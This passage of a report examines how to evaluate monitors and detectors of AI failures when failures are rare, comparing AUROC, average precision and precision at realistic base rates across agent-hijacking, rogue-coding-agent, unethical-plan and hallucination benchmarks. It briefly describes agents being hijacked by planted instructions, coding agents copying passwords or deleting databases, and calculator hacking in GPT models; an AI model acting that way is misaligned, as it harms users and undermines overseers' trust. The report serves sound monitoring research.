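Siblini and colleagues checked their formula on credit-card payments, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. It gave nearly the same values as averaging over many samples, each made by discarding legitimate payments at random until fraud reached the reference share.

The logistic regression's calibrated average precision is 0.52 when 10% of inputs are attacks, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%. The value at 2% is about ten times what random scores would achieve. It is also three times the detector's precision at its actual cut-off (the share of its alerts that are real attacks), because the average includes stricter cut-offs that catch fewer attacks with fewer false alarms.

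The choice of reference prevalence can change which detector ranks first. Siblini and colleagues compared how different metrics ranked 30 models on each of about 600 datasets. The rankings were mostly similar when the classes were roughly balanced. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positive cases, the metrics often ranked different models first, and average precision calibrated to a 50% prevalence gave rankings closer to those of AUROC than to those of ordinary average precision. The researchers advise using the lowest prevalence that the developer expects in deployment, to anticipate the worst case.

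### AUROC or average precision

AUROC ignores prevalence, so many researchers distrust it when bad cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate, mislead readers who take a low false-positive rate to mean few false alarms. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC potentially "deceptive under severe class imbalance". *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rules out AUROC for applications that must limit the share of detections that are false.

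McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models when one class is rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The usual citation was a 2006 paper in which Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich argued that precision-recall curves can be more informative, but not that models should be ranked by the area under them.

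The mathematical part of their case is a pair of formulas. Put the cut-off at the score of each bad case in turn and average over these cut-offs:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − share of good cases × average of (false-positive rate ÷ share of all cases flagged)

For a given test set, the only model-dependent difference between AUROC and AUPRC is that AUPRC divides the false-positive rate by the share of cases flagged. This share is small at a strict cut-off, so a false alarm there lowers AUPRC much more. McDermott and colleagues prove that if a model ranks a bad case just below a good one, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more if they are near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a team that can inspect only the highest-scoring cases, and AUROC suits one that must miss as few bad cases as possible, however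 rare those are.

The AgentDrift results show this difference. They include AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model, here Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The last column uses cut-offs meant to catch 80% of attacks.

| Detector | AUROC | Average precision at 2% attacks | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
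| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.152 | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 0.089 | 8.3% |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.232 | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.382 | 23.8% |

The behaviour-only detector has clearly better average precision than AlignmentCheck but somewhat worse AUROC. At the cut-off in use, it raises more false alarms and catches about as many failures. An analyst with time for only a few alerts might still prefer it, because its top-ranked alerts are more often correct. Neither average precision nor AUROC is a substitute for precision at the chosen cut-off.

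Selecting models by AUPRC can also favor groups of users in which failures are more common. In a simulation by McDermott and colleagues, 5% of cases in one group and 1% in another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the model changes that most improved overall AUPRC helped mainly the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking worse for the second. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking for both. On real datasets, where the groups differed less, the results were mixed. A hospital that selected checks by AUPRC could still get improvements mainly for departments with many bad questions.

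Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, also defend AUROC. They simulated classifiers of fixed quality on 10,000 cases with 1%, 10% or 50% positives. AUROC stayed the same, but AUPRC changed drastically, and neither subtracting the prevalence from AUPRC nor dividing AUPRC by it corrected for this. They suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate such as 10% when only the highest-scoring cases matter. A 10% limit is too loose for rare failures, because at 2% prevalence a detector with that false-positive rate has a precision of at most 17%, even if it catches every failure.

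The areas under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) often rank models the same way. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that they can rank two models differently only if the models' curves cross, and adds that precision-recall curves are imprecise when there are few bad cases. The journal version (Beam, 2025) concludes that AUROC is generally better at telling models apart, but that AUPRC is better for comparing strong classifiers when the outcome is rare. Developers choosing between two good safety checks are often in that second situation.

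### Harmless cases that look suspicious

The 7.6% precision of the logistic regression also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. AgentDrift has ordinary ones and *hard negatives*, which are good cases that look like bad ones. The detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. With attacks fixed at 2%, its precision is

- 11.7% if all harmless sessions are ordinary
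- 7.6% with the benchmark's mix, in which 27% are hard negatives
- 3.9% if all are hard negatives

Replacing the benchmark's mix of harmless sessions with only hard negatives, the ones that resemble attacks, lowers precision as much as halving the attack rate to 1% would. Reweighting the results to the real attack rate does not correct for this, so a developer also needs to know what share of harmless sessions in real traffic resemble attacks.

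Abbasi and colleagues exclude failed attacks, in which the agent reads the planted instructions but does not carry them out, from the precision figures. The logistic regression flagged 21.8% of these sessions, and a security team might want those alerts.

### One monitor on two benchmarks

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, using recordings of five language models at work. None of the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on either benchmark, reached 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. AlignmentCheck's scores may be somewhat inflated because Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo.

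The next table uses the monitor's own decision rule, which flags a session if any step looks wrong.

| Benchmark | Model behind the monitor | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
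| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

On AgentDojo, the two versions have almost the same AUROC, but the Claude version has more than three times the precision of the Llama version. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flags eight times as many harmless sessions as it does on AgentDojo, and its precision falls below the Llama version's. Sensitivity differs by only a few points throughout, so nearly all the variation in precision comes from the false-positive rate.

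That rate is also hard to measure on AgentDojo, which has 2,294 hijacked sessions and only 392 harmless ones. The best result is 32%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 59%. Adding more hijacked sessions would hardly narrow that interval.

Huang and colleagues show how misleading a test with few negative cases can be. The precision of their detector of economic announcements ranged from 100% down to 18%, depending on the set of candidate times. The detector was meant to fire only on price moves ten times larger than normal, but it mistakenly compared moves over two minutes with the normal variation over one second. Random price movements spread about eleven times as far in two minutes as in one second, so the detector fired in about 36% of ordinary periods.

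The scaling mistake had no visible effect on the Federal Reserve's meeting days, when every candidate was a real announcement. It became obvious on the set where only about one candidate in ten was real. In a simulation with 2% real events, the faulty detector had a precision of 5%, while a correctly scaled detector with a cut-off that looked similarly strict had a precision of 88%.

### Two benchmarks that report precision at a realistic rate

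Some designers now state what their results would mean if failures were rarer. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors of coding agents that go rogue, for example by copying out passwords or deleting a database. Their best monitor asks GPT-4.1-mini at every step whether the agent's action is safe. On 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, it flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones. A simpler monitor, which matches the agent's code against 847 suspicious patterns, flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs and 77.8% of the clean ones.

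Felicia and colleagues calculated precision for a rogue rate of 8.1%. The other columns apply the same formula to their results.

| Share of runs that are rogue | 50% | 8.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, GPT-4.1-mini | 94% | 60% | 15% | 2% |
| Precision, pattern matching | 53% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

An alert from the pattern matcher gives an operator almost no information, because its precision is barely higher than the share of runs that are rogue, whatever that share is. Alerts from the GPT-4.1-mini monitor are informative at every base rate, but if 1% of runs were rogue, it would still raise about 55 false alarms for every 9 or 10 rogue runs it caught. A specific kind of misbehaviour can be rarer than 0.1%. Calculator hacking, which OpenAI first found in GPT-5.1, occurred in about 0.035% of GPT-5.4's responses.

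The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in StepShield's larger test set, 639 of 7,935. Its designers chose that share and call it realistic and conservative, because other benchmarks report failure rates of 24% and more. But those benchmarks put agents in situations meant to reveal failures, so their rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

The precision at 8.1% is also uncertain, because the 5.6% false-positive rate comes from only six false alarms in 108 clean runs. The true rate could plausibly be from 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put precision between 42% and 77%. All 108 clean runs had the same tasks as the rogue runs, so they may be harder to distinguish from rogue runs than ordinary work would be. In the larger test set, 91% of the clean runs come from separate tasks, and the monitor might raise fewer false alarms on them.

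StepShield also counts a rogue run as caught even if the alert comes before the agent has done anything wrong. These premature alerts made up 7% of GPT-4.1-mini's catches and more than three-quarters of the pattern matcher's. Counting them as false alarms lowers GPT-4.1-mini's precision at 8.1% from 60% to 56%.

*PreAct-Bench* tests whether monitors can recognise that a plan is leading to unethical action when they see only the harmless-looking steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, a professor changes admission criteria in preparation for favouring certain applicants. The benchmark's 8% rate, as noted earlier, is only a proxy.

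| Monitor | F1 on balanced data | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B (without reasoning) | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (without reasoning) | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% |

Gemma has the highest F1 of the four monitors on balanced data, but about two-thirds of its alerts would be false if only 8% of plans were unethical. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed almost a third of the unethical plans. Across all plans, no monitor met the benchmark's standard of at most 25% missed and at least 70% precision, though GPT-5.4 met it on the academic plans, where it missed 22%.

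When failures are very rare, a detector may have low precision even if it raised no false alarms in testing. One of the AgentDrift detectors, which reads the full text of each session, flagged 76.3% of attacks and none of the 825 harmless sessions, largely because the wording of the generated sessions reveals which ones are attacks. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.45%. At that rate, its precision would be about 77% if 2% of sessions were attacks, but only about 15% if 0.1% were.

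### Moving the cut-off

All these precision figures assume that the developer leaves the cut-off where it was in the test. If a detector's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the cases with a score of 80% really are bad, the right cut-off for a new prevalence follows from the odds calculation in the previous section:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a bad case in traffic ÷ odds of a bad case in the test set)

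If 2% of real cases are bad, an output that scores 50% on the balanced scale has a 2% chance of being bad in real traffic, or odds of 1 to 49. Calibrated precision multiplies each false alarm by the same factor of 49.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the usual cut-off of 50% is appropriate when both classes are about equally common and both errors about equally serious. At 2% prevalence, a developer who keeps that cut-off flags cases with as little as a 1 in 50 chance of being bad, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 49 times as serious as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally serious, the developer should flag a case only when its chance of being bad in real traffic is at least 50%, which corresponds to a balanced score of 98%. If a miss is ten times as serious, flagging is worthwhile from a chance of 1 in 11, or a balanced score of 83%.

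A hypothetical detector shows how much the cut-off matters. Its scores for good and bad cases follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.879. The table gives results for 1,000 cases, 20 of them bad.

| Cut-off on the balanced scale | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9 | 200 | 7% |
| 83% | 8.9 | 36 | 20% |
| 98% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 64% |

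If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the 50% cut-off is worse than having no detector. Its 200 false alarms and roughly four misses are equivalent to 241 false alarms, while missing all 20 bad cases is equivalent to 200. The 83% cut-off reduces the total to about 147, but it catches fewer than half of the bad cases, so better precision at this prevalence comes mostly from missing difficult ones. To get high precision and still catch most bad cases, the developer needs a detector that better separates bad cases from good ones.

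Changing a detector's cut-off does not change how it ranks cases. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that, for any desired sensitivity, ranking cases by their likelihood ratio and flagging those above a cut-off gives the lowest possible false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio does not depend on how common failures are. A detector trained on balanced data can therefore still rank cases well when failures are rare, provided that good and bad cases each look the same as they did in training.

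Detectors often don't meet the conditions for this correction. Some give only a yes or no, and others are overconfident. Most of the models in *PreAct-Bench*, including GPT-5.4, gave estimates clustered near the extremes when judging how likely a plan was to turn unethical, while human ratings were spread fairly evenly across the scale. In these cases, a developer has to find the cut-off by running the detector on harmless cases and seeing how many it flags.

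Cut-offs can also fail when the agent's environment changes. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names to imitate an agent with entirely new tools, the false-positive rate at the same cut-off rose from 19% to 66% for the logistic regression and from 4.5% to 74% for the neural network. In a separate test on kinds of work that the detectors had not seen in training, the researchers used 200 unlabelled sessions to reset the cut-offs so that the detectors would flag about as many sessions as before. This lowered the logistic regression's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, but after the reset the neural network caught only 12–27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate.

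## When the cases inside a stratum are not the ones users send

Reweighting assumes that the cases within each stratum are as hard in real traffic as in the benchmark. If a stratum's *case mix* (its mix of easy, hard and borderline cases) differs between the two, the estimate will be wrong even when the stratum shares are correct.

### Easy and hard cases in one stratum

Suppose a check flags 95% of blatantly ambiguous questions and 30% of subtly ambiguous ones. Its sensitivity for the whole stratum is

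sensitivity = 0.95 × share of blatant questions + 0.30 × share of subtle questions

The table applies this to a hospital where 25 of every 1,000 questions are ambiguous.

| Blatant | Subtle | Sensitivity | Ambiguous questions missed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 82% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 9.4 |
| 20% | 80% | 43% | 14.3 |

If the benchmark has the mix in the first row and the hospital has the mix in the last row, reweighting predicts four or five missed questions, but the hospital gets 14. A bigger test would not help, because sampling error is not the main problem. With 1,050 ambiguous questions, the margin of error on the 82% is only about 2 points, but the figure is 39 points too high for this hospital.

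If designers label blatant and subtle questions and report them separately, the two kinds become separate strata and reweighting works again. Lee and colleagues did something like this in SCARE, where they reported separate results for unclear references, bare keywords and vague words. For both Two-Stage and Single-Turn, recall on ambiguous questions equals the simple average of the three figures, which implies that the benchmark contains about equal numbers of each kind. A hospital's ambiguous questions might instead be 80% vague words and 10% each of the other two kinds. Two-Stage's recall would then drop from 36.4% to about 26% and Single-Turn's from 31.6% to about 30%, which would put Single-Turn ahead.

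Depending on the mix of these three kinds, Two-Stage's recall can range from 22% to 57%, while Single-Turn's stays between 29% and 33%. A benchmark estimate is therefore more reliable for a check that performs evenly across the kinds. Recall on the unanswerable stratum also depends on the mix. If a hospital's unanswerable questions were split evenly between SCARE's two groups of missing-column questions, with no small talk or requests for things that SQL cannot do, recall would fall from 93% to 87% for Two-Stage and from 71% to 57% for Single-Turn.

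The case mix affects the traffic average most in the largest stratum. Sound questions with a correct query made up 68.8% of the traffic assumed earlier. If Single-Turn preserved 90% of a hospital's correct queries instead of 97.9%, perhaps because they were longer or more unusual than SCARE's, its traffic average would fall by 5.4 points. Halving its recall on ambiguous questions would lower the average by only 0.4 points.

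The wrong queries come from seven text-to-SQL systems, and the weak systems presumably contributed more of them than the strong ones. If a hospital uses a strong system, its check receives only the mistakes that such a system still makes, and these may be harder to spot. In *K-FinHallu*, a detector's score depended heavily on which model had written the errors.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

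Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses *spectrum effect* to mean variation in a test's performance between groups of people.

In one hypothetical example, a family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infections of the nose and throat. One report compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. Another report covers a cross-section of the general population and finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. About 10% of the doctor's patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection. For these patients, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection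 using the first report's figures, but 50% using the second's. Both calculations use the doctor's 10% prevalence, so the gap comes entirely from who was tested in each report.

In a *case-control study*, researchers recruit people with the disease separately from people without it. Designers of balanced benchmarks often similarly collect bad cases from one source and good cases from another. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021), the patients in case-control studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity.

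Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of 184 diagnostic studies by Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in which case-control studies overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold compared with studies that recruited patients and controls together from one population. This ratio is the likelihood ratio of a positive result divided by that of a negative one. A test with 86% sensitivity and specificity has about a third of the diagnostic odds ratio of a test with 91% for both, so a threefold difference is smaller than it sounds. In the family doctor's example, the ratio differs by a factor of about 35, so the example exaggerates the typical effect.

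Selective recruitment can inflate results even without a separate control group. When researchers tested every eligible patient in turn, ultrasound scans by emergency clinicians detected 70% of blood clots in the leg, with a specificity of 89%. Other studies, which did not recruit patients this way, reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that those studies may have left out complicated patients or unclear scans.

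The effect arises because many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. Slightly inaccurate measurements will misclassify many people with a true value of 6.9 or 7.1, but hardly anyone with a value of 5 or 12. Error rates therefore depend on how many people are close to the threshold. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated one such test in two populations, each with a prevalence of 20%. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the true values followed a single bell curve, but 98% and 99% when sick and healthy people formed two separate groups, as they might in a case-control study.

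In the population with a single bell curve, error rates also change with prevalence. As the curve moves down, fewer people exceed the limit and most of those who do are only just above it, so sensitivity falls. More of the healthy people are well below the limit, so specificity rises. Real studies tend to follow this pattern. Cochrane reviews published between 2003 and 2020 contain 6,909 diagnostic studies that did not use a case-control design. The quarter of studies with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a sick person and 0.47 times the odds of clearing a healthy one, compared with the quarter with the lowest. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% where the disease is rare would have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 81% where it is common.

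Leeflang and colleagues (2013) examined 23 meta-analyses and found a significant link between prevalence and test accuracy in about a third of them, though some shifts reached 40 percentage points. Prevalence itself may not cause these shifts. A clinic where a disease is common usually sees more advanced cases, and may also use a different cut-off or a different method of confirming the diagnosis.

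Ambiguity, too, is a matter of degree, as Gomm and colleagues' questions about the average temperature showed. If safety checks follow the medical pattern, then when bad cases are rarer in use than in a balanced test, a check will miss a larger share of them than it did in the test, but it will also flag a smaller share of the good ones.

### Planted errors and natural errors

For language models, the case mix depends largely on where the errors come from. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, divide benchmarks for hallucination detectors into three groups:

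- *Natural* benchmarks contain errors that models made while doing the task as intended.
- *Semi-natural* benchmarks also contain models' own errors, but the designers arranged conditions that produce more of them, for example by withholding a document needed for the answer.
- *Synthetic* benchmarks contain errors that the designers created, for example by altering a correct text or telling a model to write a false answer.

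Belikova and Rykov warn that good performance on synthetic errors does not necessarily transfer to natural ones, because the process of making the errors can leave traces in the text. SCARE mixes natural and synthetic cases. Its wrong queries for sound questions are natural errors, but many of its ambiguous and unanswerable questions are synthetic, although real text-to-SQL systems wrote the queries for them.

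Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested the same detectors on deliberately generated errors and naturally occurring ones. In the HaluEval benchmark, GPT-3.5 wrote false answers on request. In RAGTruth and the researchers' own TRIVIA+, human annotators labelled errors in answers that models had written without being told to include any. A detector based on the small open model Mistral-7B, trained on examples from the benchmark it was tested on, reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+.

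Prevalence explains almost none of the gap in F1 between HaluEval and TRIVIA+. F1 depends on prevalence, and half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with 35% of TRIVIA+'s. But based on the published precision and recall, the detector's F1 on HaluEval would still be above 99% if only 35% of the answers were hallucinated. AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence, is also lower on TRIVIA+.

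| AUROC | HaluEval (synthetic) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |

(SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the question several times and looks for contradictions.)

HaluEval's errors seem to have regularities that a detector can learn from training examples. They are not easier for every detector, since the prompted judge did about equally well on all three benchmarks. A developer who tested on HaluEval would choose the trained detector, which is better there by a wide margin, but SelfCheckGPT is slightly better on TRIVIA+.

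The benchmarks also differ in the length of their source documents, which average 344 characters in HaluEval and 9,300 in TRIVIA+, and TRIVIA+ has fewer training examples and less certain labels. Document length can explain only part of the gap, because the trained detector's F1 on TRIVIA+ was only 72.5% even when the documents had fewer than 1,000 characters. Wrong labels don't fully explain it either. When Chen and colleagues randomly flipped 15% of the test labels, the judge's F1 fell from 69.4% to 60.9%, much less than the trained detector's 33-point drop. TRIVIA+ isn't a random sample of ordinary answers, though. To find more hallucinations, the researchers picked questions for which one model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer.

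Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for the regularities directly. In four popular benchmarks, as they set them up, the correct and hallucinated answers both appear in the text that the model processes. A simple comparison of the answers' wording separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The comparison needs the reference answer, so it can't serve as a detector, but it shows that a high score on HaluEval is possible without any information about whether the model was unsure or mistaken.

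They also tested their own detector, DRIFT, which reads a model's internal activations. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. This is cleaner evidence than a comparison of different benchmarks, because both results come from HaluEval and the main change was who wrote the answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the way researchers built these benchmarks explains much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. On RAGTruth, nearly all the methods they tried had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.57, and only one, at 0.78, did much better than guessing. Most of the methods rely on a model's internal states or on how confident and consistent it is. Chen and colleagues' trained detector and prompted judge, which read the answer alongside its source, reached 0.87 and 0.83 on the same benchmark. The natural errors in RAGTruth are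 therefore detectable, but apparently not with most of the methods that did well on HaluEval.

### Twenty errors in 1,161 peer reviews

A more direct test is to train a detector on synthetic errors and run it on ordinary texts. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this with reviews of scientific papers. They had a language model insert false statements about the papers, such as a wrong number or a misnamed method, into genuine reviews from machine-learning conferences, and trained detectors to tell the altered reviews from the originals.

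Two experts then checked 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS 2024 reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found 20 reviews with a genuine error, a prevalence of 1.7%. The intervals and the precision in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Detector | Errors caught, of 20 | 95% interval | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 62–97% | 3 | 85% |
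| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 20 | 83–100% | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 75–100% | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 83–100% | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on synthetic errors | 16 | 56–94% | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 46–88% | 388 | 3% |

Lin and colleagues emphasise that the trained Qwen3-32B found every error, which makes it useful for narrowing 1,161 reviews down to 272 for a person to read. But 20 errors are too few to show that it is more sensitive than Claude. The two disagreed on only three of them, and if they were equally sensitive, all three disagreements would favour the same detector a quarter of the time. Chance cannot explain the difference in false alarms, 252 for Qwen and 3 for Claude. Tighter intervals on sensitivity would require many more errors, and finding 100 at this rate would mean reading about 5,800 reviews.

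The trained detectors were not clearly less sensitive to real errors than to synthetic ones. On altered NeurIPS reviews, the trained Qwen3-32B caught 85% of the synthetic errors and the trained Qwen2.5-7B caught 87%, and both figures lie within the intervals for real errors. The false-positive rate changed more, rising from about 13% to 22% for the larger model and from about 11% to 23% for the smaller one. For the larger model, reweighting the synthetic results to a prevalence of 1.7% gives a precision of about 10%, compared with the measured 7%.

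How Lin and colleagues selected clean reviews may explain the extra false alarms. They used only reviews that a language model judged to agree with the conference's summary of the reviews, to avoid starting from unreliable ones. These reviews probably had fewer errors than average, much as controls in a case-control study can be healthier than average. Ordinary reviews also repeat exaggerated claims from the papers, which the detector tends to mistake for the reviewer's errors. In a separate check of 200 flagged passages from a larger set of reviews, experts confirmed only 11 as errors.

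The untrained Qwen3-32B caught 95% of the real errors but only 61% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic errors may be harder to catch because each is a small change to a fluent text. The experts may also have found mainly the conspicuous real errors. In that case, the 20 real errors are an easy sample, and some of the "false alarms" are real errors that the experts overlooked. A sample of natural errors can therefore be skewed too, because it includes only the errors people noticed.

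### Detectors learn the mix they are trained on

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the trained detector's performance fell more than the prompted judge's when the errors changed. Huang and Lane (2026) found a similar pattern in *SHAM-Bench*, which compared seven detectors on 6,461 texts from six datasets. The scores below are average F1 for marking the exact unsupported words.

The PsiloQA detector was trained on texts of which 96% contained a hallucination. Its F1 was 0.556 on a set of questions where a third of the words in the answers were hallucinated, but 0.072 on a set from RAGTruth where only 4% were, because it marked far too many words as hallucinated. A high F1 is harder to reach when few words are hallucinated, but a detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.865 on the same RAGTruth set.

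That detector, trained mostly on texts with few errors, had the opposite problem of marking too little when errors were common. It scored 0.835 on summaries from RAGTruth but 0.357 on summaries by older systems, in which 47% of the words were hallucinated. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers only prompted, varied less. Its scores stayed between 0.40 and 0.60 on all six types of task, while those of the detector trained on RAGTruth ranged from 0.35 to 0.87.

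Huang and Lane conclude that balancing the classes in the training data is not enough. They recommend including enough examples of rare errors while preserving, or explicitly modelling, the distribution of texts the detector will receive in use. If a balanced test set has the same balance and source as the training set, developers may not see a detector's tendency to flag too much or too little until they run it on other texts.

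### What an agreement filter removes

SCARE keeps a question written by GPT-4o only if all three annotators agree on its category, which makes the labels more trustworthy. But people disagree most about borderline questions, so the filter also makes the stratum easier.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that GPT-4o writes equal numbers of blatantly and subtly ambiguous questions, and that each annotator independently recognises 95% of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones. All three will recognise 86% of the blatant questions but only 22% of the subtle ones, so the finished stratum will be 80% blatant. For the check at the start of this section, the filter alone would raise sensitivity from 62.5% to 82%. If two votes out of three were enough, the stratum would be about 60% blatant and the sensitivity 69%.

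Studies of medical scans have a similar problem with unclear results. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries. Calcium deposits can make part of an artery unreadable on these scans. When the analysts counted unreadable results as errors, the AUROC was 0.93. The other methods, which included leaving out the unreadable segments or the patients who had them, gave 0.96 to 0.99.

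Dropping the filter would create a different problem, since mistakes in the human labels could make a detector look worse than it is. In *SHAM-Bench*, GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that human annotators had marked as hallucinated. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify these misses, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling mistakes, though that is one model's judgement of another.

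Pavlou and colleagues recommend keeping indeterminate results and reporting them separately. Benchmark designers could do the same with questions on which annotators disagree. In a hospital, a question that three readers understand differently is a good candidate for clarification, so a check needs to handle such cases well.

Question wording matters especially in SCARE because half of the cases are ambiguous or unanswerable questions, which a check can judge without looking at the candidate query. Two-Stage's classifier never sees the query, yet it rejects more of these questions than Single-Turn, which does see it. For this half of the benchmark, a good score is mainly evidence that a check classifies questions well, and that skill may not carry over to inspecting a model's output.

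A classifier might also use the style of the questions to tell sound ones from bad ones. GPT-4o wrote bad questions but also rephrased the sound ones for MIMIC-IV and eICU, so its style should be a weaker clue there. The sound questions for MIMIC-III came from an older dataset, so style could be a stronger clue. But synthetic questions are not always easier. Two-Stage recognised fewer of SCARE's newly written missing-column questions than of those from EHRSQL, many of which came from the hospital poll.

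### Why designers still plant errors

Natural errors rarely show why a check fails, because they differ from correct outputs in many ways at once. In a controlled test, the designers know what they changed. *EHR-RobustGym* compares pairs of questions that differ in a single condition, so if a model handles one and not the other, that condition is very likely the reason. Belikova and Rykov also say that synthetic benchmarks let designers target particular kinds of error and balance the classes.

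*HalluPeer* has enough inserted errors to compare how well a model identifies different types. The errors belong to nine broad types, and when Lin and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to name the type of error in a sentence, its F1 was 0.66 for wrong numbers but only 0.15 for exaggeration. The 20 natural errors would average about two per type, far too few for such a comparison.

The argument holds only if the planted error is the main difference between the good and bad cases. In HaluEval the answers also differed in wording, so a researcher could have wrongly concluded from DRIFT's 0.96 that a model's activations reveal its false answers. Most of that score came from the supplied text. A control that uses only the wording, like Hussain and Kantarcioglu's, can expose this problem.

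Testing a detector on errors from a different model is another safeguard. Lin and colleagues trained their detector on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted and tested it on errors from Mistral and Llama models. Its F1 changed by no more than 2 points, so it had probably not just learned Qwen's style. But the researchers could not have predicted the rise in false alarms on ordinary reviews from this test, because it changed only the errors and not how they had selected the clean reviews.

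## Test designs that combine balanced and natural samples

Test designers can collect many rare cases and still estimate performance in real traffic, provided they record how each case got into the test set.

### Sampling a log at known rates

In this invented example, a hospital has a log of 100,000 questions and wants to know how many are ambiguous. A filter that takes little compute, such as a small language model, marks 5,000 of them as possibly ambiguous. The hospital randomly draws 1,000 of the marked questions and 1,000 of the rest, and people label all 2,000.

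| | In the log | Sampled | Ambiguous in the sample | Each stands for | Estimate for the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 5,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 5 questions | 2,000 |
| Not marked | 95,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 95 questions | 950 |

The weighted estimate is 2,950 ambiguous questions, or 3.0% of the log, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Without the weights, the estimate would be 20.5% (410 of 2,000).

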